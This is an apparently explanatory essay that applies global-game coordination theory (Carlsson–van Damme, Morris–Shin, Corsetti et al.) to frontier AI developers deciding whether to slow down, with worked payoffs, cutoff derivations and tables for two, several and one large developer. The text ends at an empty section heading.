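# Global games with a few large and unequal frontier AI developers

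## How a global game models the decision to slow down

A global game is a model of coordination in which each player receives a slightly different private signal about the same situation. Each player gains by acting if enough others act and loses otherwise, and must decide using only its own signal. Carlsson and van Damme (1993) introduced the idea in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, and economists have since applied it to currency crises, bank runs and joint investments. It also fits the decision about whether to slow down that now faces frontier AI developers, the few companies that train the most capable models.

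At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would back a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed, and added that an enforceable agreement to slow down together is very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) open *Racing to Ruin* with that exchange and ask why coordination is so hard if both men want it.

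Deciding whether to slow down is hard partly because the evidence is ambiguous. The worry is self-accelerating progress, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors, so each generation arrives sooner than the last. A jump in research output at one laboratory could be the start of this loop or a one-off gain. Each developer sees its own laboratory best and has to guess what is happening at the others. One developer may therefore find the signs alarming while another finds them ordinary, and neither knows what the other has concluded.

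### The payoffs, and two outcomes under common knowledge

Suppose many developers each hold a small share of frontier capacity. Each chooses either to slow, by pausing or reducing frontier development, or to continue. The slowdown works if the share of capacity that slows reaches a required share, θ, which is low when warning signs are strong. The loss from slowing, t, is what a developer loses by slowing as a fraction of what it gains from a slowdown that works, and is between 0 and 1.

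| | Share slowing reaches θ | Share slowing falls short of θ |
|---|---|---|
| Developer slows | 1 − t | −t |
| Developer continues | 0 | 0 |

With t = 0.4, a developer that slows gains 0.6 if the slowdown works and loses 0.4 if it fails.

Suppose θ is 0.5 and this is common knowledge, meaning that every developer knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. If each expects the rest to slow, slowing yields 0.6 and continuing yields 0, so all slow. If each expects the rest to continue, slowing yields −0.4 and continuing still yields 0, so all continue. Both outcomes are equilibria because no developer can do better by changing only its own choice. The same holds for every θ above 0 and up to 1, and the model gives no reason to expect one outcome over the other.

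Morris and Shin (1998) faced this problem in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, which models speculators attacking a fixed exchange rate. The European exchange-rate system had been vulnerable to a successful attack for at least two years before the crisis of the early 1990s, and the Mexican peso for perhaps a year before its own crisis. A model with two equilibria can explain why attacks were possible in those years, but not why they came when they did.

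### Why a little private noise leaves one outcome

In Carlsson and van Damme's example, two firms decide whether to invest. Investing pays v if the other firm also invests and v − 1 if it doesn't, while staying out pays 0. If both firms know v and it lies between 0 and 1, there are two equilibria. Carlsson and van Damme then assume that each firm sees v only through a private signal with a small random error.

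In *Global Games*, a survey of the field, Morris and Shin (2000) analyze how two firms decide whether to invest. A firm whose signal is below 0 stays out whatever it expects its partner to do. A firm whose signal is just above 0 sees about even odds that its partner's signal is lower than its own, and so probably below 0, in which case the partner stays out. Investing then has an expected payoff of roughly minus one half, so this firm stays out too. This raises the boundary below which every firm stays out, and the same argument applies to a firm just above the new boundary. Similar reasoning lowers the boundary above which every firm invests, starting from 1, above which investing is best whatever the partner does. The two boundaries meet at one half, so the only strategy that survives is to invest if the signal is above one half and stay out if it is below.

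Carlsson and van Damme proved a general result for games with two players and two choices each: as the noise vanishes, players must choose the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a symmetric game, this means each player takes the action that is best if the other player is equally likely to choose either one. The players do not have to be identical. *Unraveling Coordination Problems* (Heijmans 2023) models two players with different costs and benefits and a project that needs both of them, and each player's choice again depends on which action would be best under that same assumption.

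Even a tiny error matters because, as Morris and Shin explain in the currency paper, noise of any size destroys common knowledge. Suppose each signal is within ε of the truth. A speculator whose signal is more than ε above some danger line knows that the economy is above the line. To know that all the others know this too, the speculator needs a signal more than 3ε above the line, since another speculator's signal may be 2ε lower. The next level of knowledge requires more than 5ε, the one after that more than 7ε, and so on, so any given signal is too low for some level. In the same way, every developer may know that the warning signs are strong while doubting that the others know it, or that the others know that it knows.

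### The benchmark with many small developers

The payoffs above come from *Does One Soros Make a Difference?* (Corsetti, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2004), which builds a currency model with one large trader and many small ones. The paper starts with a version that leaves out the large trader, and that version is the benchmark for what follows.

Each developer sees a private signal x = θ + σe, where e is a random error, symmetric around zero with cumulative distribution F, and σ sets how noisy the signal is. A low signal means strong warning signs. Each developer slows if its signal is at or below a cutoff x*. Two conditions determine x* and the critical state θ*, the highest required share at which a coordinated slowdown still happens.

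The critical-mass condition concerns the share that slows. When the true state is θ, a share F((x* − θ)/σ) of developers have signals below the cutoff. This share falls as θ rises, while the share needed for success rises, so the two are equal at exactly one point:

F((x* − θ*)/σ) = θ*

The indifference condition concerns the marginal developer, whose signal is exactly x*. It must expect the same from slowing as from continuing, which is zero. Its expected payoff from slowing is the probability that the slowdown works minus t, so that probability has to equal t:

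F((θ* − x*)/σ) = t

Because the errors are symmetric, the two left-hand sides add up to 1. The right-hand sides must do so too, and therefore

θ* = 1 − t

With t = 0.4, the critical state θ* is 0.6, so a slowdown succeeds if it requires 60% of frontier capacity or less and fails otherwise. If t rises to 0.7, it succeeds only up to 30%. The noise σ does not affect θ*, only the cutoff x* = 1 − t − σF⁻¹(t). With t = 0.4, normally distributed errors and σ = 0.05, a developer slows at any signal up to about 0.613.

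If the true θ is 0.8, a slowdown by all developers would work, and each would gain 0.6. Yet with σ = 0.05, almost none of them slow, even though they all know that θ is near 0.8, because each is unsure whether the others will slow. Morris and Shin find the same inefficiency in the investment example, where it is efficient for both firms to invest whenever v is above 0, but they invest only when v is above one half.

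A shorter derivation of the result starts from what the marginal developer believes about the others. The developer can estimate θ from its signal, but it can't tell whether its own error was high or low compared with everyone else's, so it considers every rank among the developers equally likely. Those with lower signals slow down, so it also considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely for the share of others slowing. For example, it sees a 10% chance that fewer than a tenth slow. The slowdown works if the share slowing is at least θ*, which has probability 1 − θ*. Setting this equal to t gives θ* = 1 − t again.

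Morris and Shin call this belief Laplacian, after Laplace's advice to treat unknown possibilities as equally likely. The belief is false away from the cutoff, since a developer with a very low signal should expect nearly everyone to slow down, but it still leads to the right choice when noise is small. A company could therefore estimate θ, treat every share of rivals slowing down as equally likely, and pick the better action. It would make the same choice as if it had worked through the endless regress of beliefs about beliefs.

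### From currency attacks to slowing

All of this transfers a model of currency attacks to AI by relabelling its parts.

| Currency model | Slowing frontier AI |
|---|---|
| A trader sells the currency short | A developer slows |
| The fixed exchange rate collapses | The slowdown works |
| Weak economy, so a small attack is enough | Strong warning signs, so a low required share |
| Interest and transaction costs of the attack | Cost of slowing, t |

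The slowdown model uses the same algebra as Corsetti and colleagues' model of currency crises, except that the outcome is now desirable. Anything they find makes a currency more vulnerable makes a slowdown easier to achieve in this model. Whether the analogy is fair depends on several assumptions, some easier to grant than others.

The most important assumption is that slowing is a strategic complement, meaning that each developer has more reason to slow when others slow. A popular alternative is to describe the decision as a prisoner's dilemma, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, continuing is each developer's best choice whatever the others do, so its beliefs about them can't lead it to slow down, and there is nothing for a global game to explain. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025)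 describes such a case, in which players race to deploy even though they expect a net loss, and voluntary pause agreements fail because they don't change the payoffs.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a calibrated model in which three racing labs take 18 months to go from automated coding to AI that surpasses top human experts, compared with 69 months under a common rule on research. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and under other prize structures they may not slow down at all. These figures describe an assumed scenario in which the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%.

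*Racing to Ruin* distinguishes the cases by comparing the hazard with the profit from further scaling. When the hazard is relatively low, a firm continues whatever its rival does. When it is high, the firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. The global game therefore applies when the hazard is high, and someone who thinks the danger is small has good reason to use the prisoner's dilemma instead. Even when the hazard is high, setting the payoff for continuing to zero leaves out developers who gain from others' restraint without slowing down themselves, a complication discussed later.

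The link between warning signs and the required share is weaker. If the evidence is plain, a partial slowdown may be enough to bring in regulators, customers and investors, who then press the remaining developers to slow down too. But Fudenberg and Koh assume that the most advanced technology alone sets the risk, so the danger remains if one firm stops and another continues. Under that assumption, a slowdown works only if every developer joins, however strong the signs. Strong signs might instead raise the value of a slowdown that works, which lowers t.

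That alternative makes a further assumption harder to satisfy. For the chain of eliminations to start, there must be some conceivable state in which slowing pays even if no other developer slows (θ at or below 0), and another in which continuing pays even if all the others slow (θ above 1). The second is easy to imagine, for instance if a developer outside the group would carry on regardless. The first requires something like a government ready to halt frontier development by itself, on terms that favour companies that slowed early. This state can be unlikely, but if developers rule it out entirely, "everyone continues" remains an equilibrium at every signal, however small the noise.

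The model also assumes a flat prior, meaning that developers consider every θ equally likely before they receive their signals. This is mostly a convenience. Morris and Shin show that any smooth prior gives nearly the same cutoff once private signals are precise enough. The model allows only a yes-or-no choice, although a real company could slow down partially, such as by cutting its research by a tenth. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner proved that a single outcome survives with any number of actions and players, though which one may depend on the details of the noise.

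Finally, the model assumes that no developer sees what the others are choosing. *Observing Actions in Global Games* (Grafenhofer and Kuhle, 2021) keeps the same payoffs but lets players see how many others are joining and revise their own choices until nobody wants to switch. Several equilibria return once players observe the margin by which the action is succeeding or failing with a standard error below about 0.4, on a scale where the whole population counts as 1. Companies that follow each other as closely as AI developers do could easily reach that precision. The result applies to choices that players can still revise, whereas an irreversible early move works more like extra evidence about the state.

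### Existing models of AI developers

No published global game of AI developers seems to exist as of autumn 2026. The model with the closest information structure is in *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, where two labs each have a private early-warning system and decide whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to share their evidence. Both set their thresholds for action too high because they fear losing their place in the race, so even compelling warnings fail to start joint action. The abstract does not present the model as a global game, but the result resembles the failure at θ = 0.8 above. A lab may also suspect that its rival's evidence exaggerates the danger, a reason for distrust that the benchmark lacks.

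Other models have the coordination problem but no private signals about a shared danger. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose their speed while a safety threshold advances at a steady rate, and the risk of disaster depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of that threshold. When the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium, but tied firms cannot sustain joint restraint in equilibrium. At intermediate hazards, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and at high hazards the racing equilibrium disappears. Because the firms know the hazard, the model does not determine which equilibrium they reach in the middle range, as in the game with a commonly known θ. Whether private noise would select one is an open question, since the firms move continuously and watch each other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise derives thresholds at which the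 leading country prefers a moratorium to a race. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* includes private information, but only about each competitor's capabilities.

RAND, the American research organisation, modelled the race to artificial general intelligence and suggested that incentives will favour acceleration until coordination mechanisms rest on common knowledge of the risks. In the benchmark, however, common knowledge can also put a slowdown at risk. When t = 0.4 and θ is 0.8, private signals prevent a slowdown, and common knowledge of θ makes one possible. When θ is 0.3, private signals produce a slowdown, but common knowledge makes it possible for everyone to continue instead.

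## What changes when there are only a few developers

In the benchmark, each developer is too small to affect the outcome, so it treats the share that slows as something the others decide. A developer with a fifth or a half of frontier capacity can't do that, because its own choice may determine whether the slowdown works. The payoffs are unchanged, and the developers still choose simultaneously, without seeing each other's choices.

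### Two developers

Suppose first that a slowdown works only if both developers join. Slowing reduces developer 1's payoff by t₁ and developer 2's by t₂. Developer 1 gets 1 − t₁ if both slow and −t₁ if it slows alone, so it slows if it thinks the probability that developer 2 will slow is above t₁. Similarly, developer 2 slows if it thinks the probability that developer 1 will slow is above t₂.

Each slows at signals up to a cutoff, x₁* or x₂*. What matters is how confident each can be when its signal is exactly at its own cutoff. With a flat prior, the answer depends only on the gap between the two signal errors. Developer 1, at its cutoff, expects developer 2 to slow if developer 2's error exceeds its own by no more than x₂* − x₁*. Developer 2, at its cutoff, expects developer 1 to slow if that same gap is at least x₂* − x₁*. One of these must be true and the other false, so the two probabilities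 add up to 1, whatever the distribution of the noise:

P(2 slows | x₁ = x₁*) + P(1 slows | x₂ = x₂*) = 1

If the two costs add up to less than 1, there are cutoffs at which both developers are more confident than they need to be. Both then slow at somewhat weaker warning signs too, and the cutoffs rise until even a joint slowdown would fail. If the costs add up to more than 1, at least one developer always falls short of the confidence it needs, and the cutoffs drop instead. As the noise vanishes, both therefore slow if

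t₁ + t₂ < 1

This is the risk-dominance test of the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, which compares how much the players lose by deviating alone from each equilibrium. They lose 1 − t₁ and 1 − t₂ by deviating from "both slow", and t₁ and t₂ by deviating from "both continue". The equilibrium with the larger product of losses is risk-dominant, so "both slow" is risk-dominant when (1 − t₁)(1 − t₂) is larger than t₁t₂, which is true exactly when t₁ + t₂ is below 1. The condition is therefore an instance of Carlsson and van Damme's theorem on two-player games.

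With costs of 0.7 for developer 1 and 0.2 for developer 2, for example, both slow. Developer 2 has a slightly higher cutoff, so developer 1 is 75% sure at its own cutoff that developer 2 will slow, while developer 2 is only 25% sure at its cutoff that developer 1 will. With costs of 0.55 each, both continue, although each would gain 0.45 if both slowed.

The even odds that Heijmans uses for two unequal players are a special case. He studies a planner who pays players to join a project and wants all of them to switch at the same point. With two players, this means each one puts a probability of one half on the other joining at that point. Using the selection result lowers the planner's total payment. Suppose each player has a cost of 0.7 and a benefit of 1. A planner who can't predict which equilibrium the players will reach has to pay one of them the full 0.7, after which the other joins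 without payment. Under Heijmans's scheme, the planner pays each player its cost minus half its benefit, which is 0.2 each and 0.4 in total.

Now let the required share vary, and suppose the larger developer holds 0.6 of frontier capacity and the smaller one 0.4.

| Required share θ | Who must slow | Outcome as noise vanishes |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0, up to 0.4 | Either developer | Both slow |
| Above 0.4, up to 0.6 | The larger developer | Both slow |
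| Above 0.6, up to 1 | Both developers | Both slow if t₁ + t₂ < 1; otherwise both continue |
| Above 1 | Even both together fall short | Both continue |

In the second row, the larger developer gains by slowing down regardless of what its rival does. The smaller one expects this and slows down too, because only developers that slow down are rewarded. The critical state θ* is therefore 1 if the costs add up to less than 1, and otherwise 0.6, the larger developer's share.

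In the benchmark, a cost of 0.4 gives θ* = 0.6, while two developers with that cost reach θ* = 1. With a cost of 0.6, the benchmark gives 0.4 and two developers reach 0.6. Much of this advantage disappears if, as Fudenberg and Koh assume, only the most advanced technology determines the risk. Neither developer can then make a slowdown work on its own, and the outcome depends entirely on whether t₁ + t₂ is below 1.

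Having few developers also makes the outcome less predictable near the critical state. With very many developers, individual errors average out, so the true state determines the share that slows, but the errors of only two developers don't average out. In Morris and Shin's investment example, each of two firms invests if its signal is above one half, and their choices are independent given the true state. If the true state is exactly one half, each firm invests with probability one half, so there is an even chance that exactly one invests and takes a loss. The range of states in which a firm is likely to invest alone shrinks as signals become more precise.

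### Several equal developers

Suppose N developers each hold a share 1/N and have the same cost t. *Characterising Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Basteck, Daniëls and Heinemann, 2013) discusses an attack by n players in which the unknown state is the critical mass, as it is here. It also notes that in two-action games with identical players, the selected action is the best reply to the Laplacian belief, as in the benchmark. The formula below is derived here by applying that rule to the slowdown payoffs.

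With N developers, this belief makes the number of others slowing equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 and so on up to N − 1. If the marginal developer slows too, the total is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to N. Suppose a slowdown takes at least k developers. Of the N possible totals, N − k + 1 are large enough, so the marginal developer slows if

(N − k + 1)/N > t, or equivalently k < N(1 − t) + 1

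The largest whole number that satisfies this is N(1 − t) rounded up. Dividing it by N gives the critical state:

θ* = ⌈N(1 − t)⌉ / N

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up to a whole number. For N = 2, the formula gives 1 whenever t is below one half, which agrees with t₁ + t₂ < 1. As N grows, the rounding matters less and θ* approaches the benchmark's 1 − t. The results for t = 0.35 are as follows.

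| Developers | N(1 − t) | Most that can be required | Critical state θ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.30 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.95 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 2.60 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 3.25 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 6.50 | 7 | 0.70 |
| Very many | – | – | 0.65 |

Having few developers makes a slowdown easier to achieve because each developer's own decision counts toward the number required. Suppose a slowdown succeeds only if at least four of five developers slow. A developer that slows then needs only three of the other four to join it, which has a probability of 2/5 under the uniform belief. This is above the 0.35 threshold, so it slows. If its own share counted for nothing, it would need all four others, which has a probability of only 1/5, and it would continue. This second case matches the benchmark, where each developer's share is negligible.

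The advantage over the benchmark is never negative and always less than 1/N. Averaged over all costs between 0 and 1, it is 1/(2N), or 0.25 for two developers and 0.1 for five.

At any particular cost, however, the effect is uneven, because the number of developers that must slow is a whole number. With three developers and t = 0.35, a slowdown that needs all three narrowly fails, because the marginal developer sees a one-in-three chance that both others slow, which is just below t. If t were 0.33, the slowdown would succeed, and θ* would rise from 0.67 to 1. For the same reason, consolidation can raise or lower θ*. At t = 0.35, going from five equal developers to three lowers θ* from 0.80 to 0.67, while going from three to two raises it to 1.

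If a slowdown needs every developer, adding a developer always lowers the limit on t. The marginal developer assigns a probability of 1/N to all the others slowing, so t must be below 1/N. The limit is 0.5 for two developers, 0.2 for five and 0.1 for ten.

Basteck and colleagues derive a version of this condition for players with unequal costs. In their example, each producer supplies one input for a final good, and the smallest contribution sets the output. Applied to slowing, their condition requires the costs of all N developers to add up to less than 1. Two developers with costs of 0.3 each would slow together, but if the slowdown also needed a third with a cost of 0.5, all three would continue.

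The limit is 1 for the same reason as with two developers. If the warning signs grow steadily stronger, the developers pass their cutoffs one after another, and exactly one is last. A developer at its cutoff can count on all the others only if it is last, and the probabilities of being last add up to 1 across the group. Each additional developer whose consent is necessary means that this fixed total is divided among more developers.

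### One outcome survives even among unequal developers

Real developers differ in size and cost, so the rule for identical players isn't enough. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner (2003) proved in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* that vanishing noise leaves a single outcome for any number of players and actions, even when the players' payoffs differ. As Morris and Shin describe it, the theorem requires strategic complements and extreme states in which each action is best whatever the other players do. A change in the state must also push every player's incentives in the same direction, and payoffs must vary continuously with the state.

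The proof starts by supposing that two different sets of cutoffs, one high and one low, are both equilibria. It then raises all the low cutoffs by the same distance until none is below its counterpart in the high set and one developer's two cutoffs coincide. At its raised cutoff, that developer has the same beliefs about the others as at its original low cutoff, because the gaps between the cutoffs haven't changed. But its warning signs are weaker than at the low cutoff, where it was indifferent between slowing and continuing, so it should now prefer to continue. Yet the others are at least as ready to slow as in the high set, where it was also indifferent at this signal, so continuing can't be better. This contradiction disappears only if the distance is zero, which means that the two sets were the same. The argument assumes a flat prior, but that assumption again matters little once signals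 are precise.

The slowdown game doesn't quite meet the theorem's conditions. With shares of 0.6 and 0.4, moving θ from 0.65 to 0.75 doesn't change payoffs, because a slowdown needs both developers in either case. Payoffs also jump at θ = 0.6 and θ = 1. Basteck and colleagues handle such a game by placing it between two others that do meet the conditions. If the selected outcome is the same in those two games, the game between them has that outcome too, except possibly at the few states where the selection jumps.

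They also prove that the outcome selected at a given state depends only on the payoffs at that state and on the distribution of the noise, so the table for two developers could treat each range of θ separately. How the warning signs are interpreted also matters less, because signs that lower the required share and signs that lower the cost of slowing lead to the same choice whenever they produce the same payoffs. The extreme states must still be possible, but it doesn't matter how near they are.

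### When the distribution of noise matters

Even if only one outcome survives for each pattern of noise, that outcome can differ between patterns. Frankel and colleagues therefore distinguish uniqueness from noise-independent selection, which means that the outcome selected as noise vanishes doesn't depend on how the noise is distributed among players. If a slowdown game has this property, we can predict the result without knowing which company has the best evidence. Two-player games with two actions always have it, and so do two-action games with any number of identical players.

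The property can hold even when the players' beliefs are very different. Morris and Shin consider three players with the same payoffs, two of whom receive much more precise signals than the third. The payoff from acting is θ if both others act, θ − z if one does and θ − 1 if neither does, where z is between 0 and 1. If z = 0.2, each well-informed player at the cutoff sees a 20% chance that both others act, a 50% chance that one does and a 30% chance that neither does. The poorly informed player sees a 60% chance that both others act and a 40% chance that neither does, because those two have almost the same signal and so act alike. All three players switch to acting at θ = 0.4, as would a player who considered the three possibilities equally likely.

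One condition that guarantees this is that the game has a potential function, an idea Morris and Shin credit to Monderer and Shapley. A potential function assigns a single number to each combination of choices, so that whenever one player changes its choice, the number changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. Players therefore respond to each other as if the potential were everyone's payoff. In games with strategic complements, vanishing noise selects the combination with the highest potential, whatever the noise's distribution.

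In the slowdown game, the potential is the sum of what each developer gains or loses as it joins, with developers joining one at a time. With five equal developers, t = 0.35 and a slowdown that needs four of them, the first three lose 0.35 each and the fourth and fifth gain 0.65 each, so the total is 0.25. This is higher than the potential of zero when nobody slows, so all five slow. If the slowdown needs all five, the first four lose 0.35 each and only the last gains 0.65, so the total is −0.75 and everyone continues. Both results match the formula for N equal developers.

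A potential exists only if the developers' total gain from joining one at a time doesn't depend on the order in which they join. The order doesn't matter when developers are equal in size, even if their costs differ, because the same number always join before there are enough for the slowdown to succeed. It also doesn't matter when the slowdown needs every developer, whatever their sizes, because only the last to join makes it succeed. In that case the total is 1 minus the sum of the costs, so the condition is that the costs add up to less than 1.

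The game has no potential when developers' sizes differ so much that some groups reach the required share and others with the same number of members do not. Suppose three developers have shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the required share is 0.6. The large developer and one small developer are enough together, but the two small ones are not. If both small developers join first, each loses t, and the large one then gains 1 − t, for a total of 1 − 3t. If the large one joins first, it loses t, and each small developer then gains 1 − t, for a total of 2 − 3t. With t = 0.4, the totals are −0.2 and 0.8. A single function that matched every developer's gain or loss from joining would give the same total in either order, so no such function exists here.

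Morris and Shin, and also Basteck and colleagues, describe another test that settles some of these cases without a potential. The test uses, for each developer, the lowest probability of all the others slowing at which that developer would slow too. If these probabilities add up to less than 1, everyone slows under any distribution of noise. In the example, each probability is t, so everyone slows if t is below one third. By the same test for continuing, everyone continues if t is above two thirds. Between those values the test is inconclusive and the noise may matter, as it does in a three-player, two-action example that Carlsson published in 1989 and in the currency model of Corsetti and colleagues, which has one large trader and many small ones.

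Adding actions can also make the noise matter. Basteck and colleagues report cases where it does, for three identical players with three actions each and for two identical players with four. A partial slowdown could therefore complicate the prediction, but a middle option can also help players coordinate on the better outcome. In their refinancing example, three lenders decide whether to support a firm, and refusing pays 1. An unsecured loan pays 0, 2/3 or 2 if neither, one or both of the others lend. The average is 8/9, so all three refuse. The firm then offers a secured loan that pays more if the project fails and less if it succeeds. When lenders choose between secured lending and refusing, secured lending pays 10/9 on average and refusing pays 1. When they choose between secured and unsecured lending, unsecured pays 14/9 on average and secured pays 13/9. All three then make the unsecured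 loans they had refused. A partial slowdown could similarly lead to a full one if it protected a developer when the others continued.

All these results assume that developers' errors are independent and that developers don't share information before choosing. A few companies can easily talk to each other, however. *Global Games with Noisy Information Sharing* (Mahdavifar, Beirami and colleagues, 2015) analyzes a game in which each player observes the state with noise and sends its observation to every other player over a noisy channel. No equilibrium then exists in which every player applies a simple cutoff to its own best estimate of the state. A message is evidence about both the danger and its sender's beliefs, and a developer should weight it differently for each purpose. Two developers with the same estimate of θ may therefore choose differently because one relied more on its rivals'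 reports. Mahdavifar and colleagues do find equilibria with a more complicated cutoff, based on the whole set of observations, when the noise is large enough. They conjecture that such symmetric equilibria don't exist at every noise level.

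## How much one large developer adds when all decide at once

An industry can also combine the two cases, with one dominant company and many small ones. Corsetti and colleagues built their full currency model for this mixture. In the slowdown version, one large developer holds a share λ of frontier capacity. The small developers together hold the remaining 1 − λ, and none of them can change the outcome alone. The payoffs are the same as before, and all developers choose at the same time.

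### Two critical states

Small developers' signals and cutoff x* are defined as in the benchmark, with noise σ and an error e distributed as F. The large developer sees y = θ + τη, where η is another symmetric error with distribution G. It slows if y is at or below its own cutoff y*.

When the true required share is θ, the small developers that slow make up (1 − λ)F((x* − θ)/σ) of frontier capacity. The highest required share they can meet without the large developer is θ₀, which solves

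(1 − λ)F((x* − θ₀)/σ) = θ₀

If the large developer slows too, it adds λ, and the highest required share becomes θ₁:

λ + (1 − λ)F((x* − θ₁)/σ) = θ₁

The slowdown works at or below θ₀ and fails above θ₁, whatever the large developer does. Between the two, the large developer's choice decides the outcome.

The large developer's own cutoff is simple. If it slows, the slowdown works whenever θ is at or below θ₁, so at its cutoff the probability of this must equal its cost:

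G((θ₁ − y*)/τ) = t

A small developer has to consider two ways of succeeding. Either θ is at or below θ₀, or θ lies between θ₀ and θ₁ and the large developer slows. At the cutoff x*, the two probabilities must add up to t:

F((θ₀ − x*)/σ) + ∫ (1/σ) f((θ − x*)/σ) G((y* − θ)/τ) dθ = t

The integral runs from θ₀ to θ₁, and f is the density of e. The first factor in the integrand is how likely the small developer thinks each θ is, and G((y* − θ)/τ) is the chance that the large developer slows at that θ.

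### Why there is only one equilibrium

Suppose the small developers all raise their cutoff x* by 0.1. More of them now slow at any given θ, so θ₀ and θ₁ both rise, but by less than 0.1. The large developer's cutoff y* rises by exactly as much as θ₁. A small developer at the new cutoff is less confident that the slowdown will work, because it sees weaker warning signs and θ₀ and θ₁ have risen by less than x*. Its confidence falls steadily from near certainty to near zero as x* rises, so it equals t at only one value of x*. The cutoff must take that value, which then determines θ₀, θ₁ and y*.

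This rules out a second equilibrium in cutoffs but not one in more complicated strategies. To rule out those too, Corsetti and colleagues use the chain of eliminations from the investment example, but at each step they work out the large developer's best reply before moving the small developers' boundary again. This extra step extends Morris and Shin's 1998 proof, which relied on all speculators being identical, to unequal ones.

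### The size effect with precise signals

The equations simplify when all signals become very precise. Both cutoffs then converge to θ₁, which becomes the critical state θ*. Its value still depends on relative precision, r = σ/τ, and is simplest when the large developer is far better informed than the small ones.

In that case, the large developer slows whenever its participation would be enough, so small developers need only worry about each other. A small developer at its cutoff considers every share of the other small ones equally likely to slow, as in the benchmark. The slowdown needs a fraction (θ* − λ)/(1 − λ) of them, so it works with probability (1 − θ*)/(1 − λ). Setting this equal to t gives

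θ* = 1 − t + λt

The benchmark's critical state was 1 − t, so the size effect is λt.

| Size of the large developer, λ | θ* when t = 0.4 | θ* when t = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A large developer helps most when developers give up a lot by slowing, because small developers then achieve little by themselves. It still helps less than concentrating all capacity in large developers would. With t = 0.4, a developer with half of capacity reaches 0.80 alongside many small rivals, while two developers with half each reach 1.

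Most of the gain comes from the small developers. With λ = 0.3 and t = 0.4, they now slow at required shares up to 0.72. Together they hold 0.7 of capacity, so a slowdown that requires 0.65 works even without the large developer's 0.3. If there were no large developer, they would all have continued at 0.65. The large developer's capacity is needed only when the required share is between 0.70 and 0.72. If the small developers had kept their old cutoff of 0.60, a slowdown requiring 0.65 would still fail, because the large developer could contribute only 0.3. It would therefore have continued too.

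Corsetti and colleagues suggest that the large player could also represent a coalition of small ones that pool their resources and information. On this reading, a binding agreement among companies with 30% of capacity would have the same effect as a single company of that size, provided that those companies decided as one.

The formula describes the most favourable case, because θ* rises with the precision of the large developer's signal relative to everyone else's. If all signals are equally precise and errors are normally distributed, the limiting equation gives about 0.75 instead of 0.80 for λ = 0.5 and t = 0.4. In a simulation by Corsetti and colleagues with equal precision and the same cost, θ* rises with λ over the whole range. Even a badly informed large developer never makes θ* lower than it would be without one, although making such a developer slightly larger may not raise θ*.

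This assumes that the large player wants the outcome. Corsetti and colleagues give the example of an American pension fund with shares in the country whose currency is under attack. The fund would prefer no attack, though it would join one that looked likely to succeed, and its presence makes attacks less likely. A leading developer with the most revenue to lose could similarly give others a reason to continue.

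The effect can also reverse when players choose when to act. In Mei Li's working paper on currency attacks, a large player brings the collapse forward if it mainly wants to get ahead of other speculators, but delays it if it mainly wants to profit from the overvalued currency for longer. A large developer could have a similar reason to wait if frontier models are most profitable just before a slowdown.

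Evidence from currency markets is also mixed. Corsetti and colleagues report that a study group set up by the Financial Stability Forum, a body of financial regulators, couldn't agree on whether large traders had played a pivotal role in the Asian crisis of 1997. An earlier study by the International Monetary Fund concluded that hedge funds had moved later than most other investors. Wei and Kim found in 1997 that large participants' positions helped predict exchange-rate volatility, but found no consistent evidence that they traded successfully.

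### When signals are less precise

With imprecise signals, a large developer no longer improves the chance of success in every state. Suppose t = 0.4, λ = 0.5 and all errors are normally distributed with σ = τ = 0.2. Solving the equations gives θ₀ ≈ 0.47 and θ₁ ≈ 0.76, compared with a single critical state of 0.60 in the benchmark.

| Required share θ | Chance of success, small developers only | Chance of success, λ = 0.5 |
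|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.55 | 100% | 90% |
| 0.65 | 0% | 78% |
| 0.80 | 0% | 0% |

At 0.55, many small developers are certain to succeed because their individual errors average out. With a large developer, success depends on that company's signal, which has a 10% chance of being too high. At 0.65, small developers alone are certain to fail, but dependence on the large developer's signal makes success probable. Corsetti and colleagues conclude that the overall effect is ambiguous away from the limit. In this example the gains are much larger than the losses, and in their own calculations with equal precision, small players are readier to act at every noise level plotted, for costs of both 0.4 and 0.6.

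The effect of a higher θ* also depends on which required shares are likely. If the required share is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, raising θ* from 0.60 to 0.72 adds 12 percentage points to the probability of a slowdown. If the required share is almost certainly near 0.9, the same increase adds almost nothing.

Prior beliefs can reverse the effect of a large player. *Big elephants in small ponds* (Bannier, 2005) finds that when the market believes the economy is weak, a currency crisis becomes more likely as a large trader gets bigger, but less likely as the trader's information gets more precise. Both effects reverse when the market is generally optimistic.

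For a slowdown, this means that if developers already believe the danger is serious, a bigger leading company makes slowing more likely, and a better-informed one makes it less likely. A plausible reason is that a company with poor information of its own relies on the shared belief, so the others can expect it to slow. If the shared belief is that the danger is small, the others expect that company to continue, and the more capacity it has, the less they can achieve by slowing.

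Bannier's result is compatible with that of Corsetti and colleagues, who assume a flat prior, which is a good approximation only when private signals are precise. That condition seems unlikely to hold for AI, because companies have little hard evidence about self-accelerating progress and a lot of shared opinion. The size effect could therefore be smaller than λt, or negative if most developers think the danger is remote.

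### How large is the largest developer?

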